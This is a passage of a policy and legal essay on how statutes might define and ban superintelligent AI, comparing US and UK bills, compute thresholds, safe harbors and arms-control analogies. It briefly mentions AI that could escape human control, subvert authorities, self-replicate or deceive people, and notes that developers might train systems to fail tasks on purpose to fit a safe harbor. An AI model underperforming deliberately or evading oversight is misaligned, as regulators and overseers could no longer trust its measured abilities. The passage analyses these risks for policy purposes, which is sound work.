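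"Most" would be easier to apply than either phrase, because all three of the company's figures, even 70%, are more than half. The words "most domains or tasks", which Stan used to paraphrase the Sanders-Casar text, also appear in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill from the year before. That bill's definition also requires that the AI be able to work autonomously for long periods on broad goals, and that it potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The imaginary system can't run a project for several years, so its developer might have a defense even if it beats humans at most tasks.

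The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not send anyone to prison under that definition, though. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence, and it uses the definition only to tell officials what to look for in their research and report to Congress. Developers would be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for releasing a system without doing so. Those duties apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the penalties depend on something a developer can count rather than on the vaguer definition.

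*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence much more strictly, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". If a criminal statute used those words and a court read them literally, a developer could escape conviction by finding one task at which some person was still as good as the system.

### Should a ban describe the harm instead?

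Some proposals avoid counting tasks and instead define the banned system by the harm it could do. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez criticized bans that define artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argued that a rule defined only by its final outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

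Hernandez was partly responding to TsviBT, a blogger who had wondered in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether a fuzzy definition was really a problem, since the law is full of them. She answered that society can tolerate a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about AGI. She expected a ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines, and thought companies would treat these as a cost of doing business. She compared this with multinationals that stay just within tax law while avoiding most of the tax it was meant to collect.

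Her argument about timing works against a law that waits for the harm, but not against one that bans the ability to cause it, as the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the nonprofit ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It covers systems that can seriously damage the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Bills of this kind rarely become law in Britain. If this one did, prosecutors could bring a case before anything went wrong, and the eight tasks the imaginary system fails would matter only if the system needed them to defeat the authorities.

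It would be hard to prove that a system could overthrow a government, because nobody can safely let it try. Experts would have to argue from simulations and from narrower tests, such as whether the system can break into a computer network. The part of the Sanders-Casar definition about disempowering humanity has the same problem. A jury might find a simulation more convincing than a dispute over how to weight 100 tasks, but jurors would still be deciding about something that had never happened.

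Hernandez wanted lawmakers to prohibit specific abilities that lead to disaster, such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically. Her model was nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. But those figures come from inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who use them to decide how much missing material would be serious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons without defining "nuclear weapon". Arms control therefore supplements a broad prohibition with precise triggers for inspection.

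She also wanted strict liability, under which the government wouldn't have to prove what a developer knew or intended. That is realistic for fines but probably not for long prison sentences in the United States. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), where the maximum sentence was ten years, the Supreme Court required proof that a gun owner knew his rifle could fire automatically.

The threat of prison also weakens her case against vague wording. Contrary to her expectation, the Sanders-Casar bill would imprison violators and the British bill would allow imprisonment. A company that risks only a fine may work right up to an unclear limit, but engineers who could go to prison will probably stay well away from it, much as cautious boards hold stockholder votes they may not need. The engineers may also abandon lawful and useful work.

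The Statement on Superintelligence also sets conditions for ending the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". The French law firm DDG observed in *The "Statement on Superintelligence" by the Future of Life Institute* (2025) that the word "prohibition" implies binding law, but that the Statement names nobody to judge whether those conditions have been met. If Congress copied them into a statute, a defendant could claim that they had already been met, and a jury might have to decide whether scientists agreed.

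### Which drafting devices would carry over?

Replacing "essentially all" with "at least 90%" would help less than it did in the tax rules on affiliated companies. Officials could count voting stock, but the imaginary system would still beat humans at 92%, 97% or 70% of tasks, depending on the list of tasks and the measure. A percentage is useful only if the statute also specifies both.

Computing power is much easier to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it's only a proxy for what a system can do. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make its own proposal less effective. The Institute for Law & AI calls a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose "governance misspecification", and discusses compute thresholds as a possible example in AI law. If developers learned to build superintelligence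 with a tenth of the computing power, a ban based on today's figure wouldn't cover it.

A safe harbor would suit this kind of proxy better. Congress could guarantee that no system trained with less than a set amount of computing power counted as superintelligence, and leave courts to decide about larger ones. Most developers would then know in advance that the ban didn't cover their systems, and a large system that was good only at weather forecasting wouldn't be illegal just because of its size. The threshold would have to be low enough to allow for better training methods, and someone would have to revise it.

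The Model Business Corporation Act suggests another kind of safe harbor, based on how much is left. The statute could protect any system that people still outperformed on at least 25 of 100 published tasks. The imaginary system fails at only eight, so its developer would fall outside the safe harbor but could still defend itself in court. Developers could train systems to fail 25 harmless tasks, so Congress would need to exclude from the safe harbor any system that has dangerous abilities or could easily be retrained to pass.

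Lists of exceptions worked for Medicare because officials knew every drug in each class. Nobody can list every gap that a future AI system might have, but Congress could name a few that don't matter, such as tasks that depend on taste or smell, so that a developer couldn't escape the ban because its system failed at them. If Congress instead listed prohibited abilities, developers might remove those abilities and release very similar systems. Gun manufacturers did this after the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, which covered certain named guns and rifles with a combination of listed features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. They removed the features and sold very similar rifles.

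Delegating the definition to an agency is the only one of these devices that could address most of the analogy's limits. An agency could list the tasks, weight them, say which tools the system and the human competitors may use, and revise all of this as the technology changed. Roll Call reports that a new board would give the Sanders-Casar department scientific and technical advice, which it would need for this work.

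Congress may not want to give up that much control over a crime. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of "advanced" AI to replace the 10^26 threshold, but the definition takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. That process might work for a single number that changes every few years, but it would be too slow for a list of tasks that testers had to update several times a year. As a compromise, Congress could set the threshold and the main kinds of task, and let the agency choose the individual tests.
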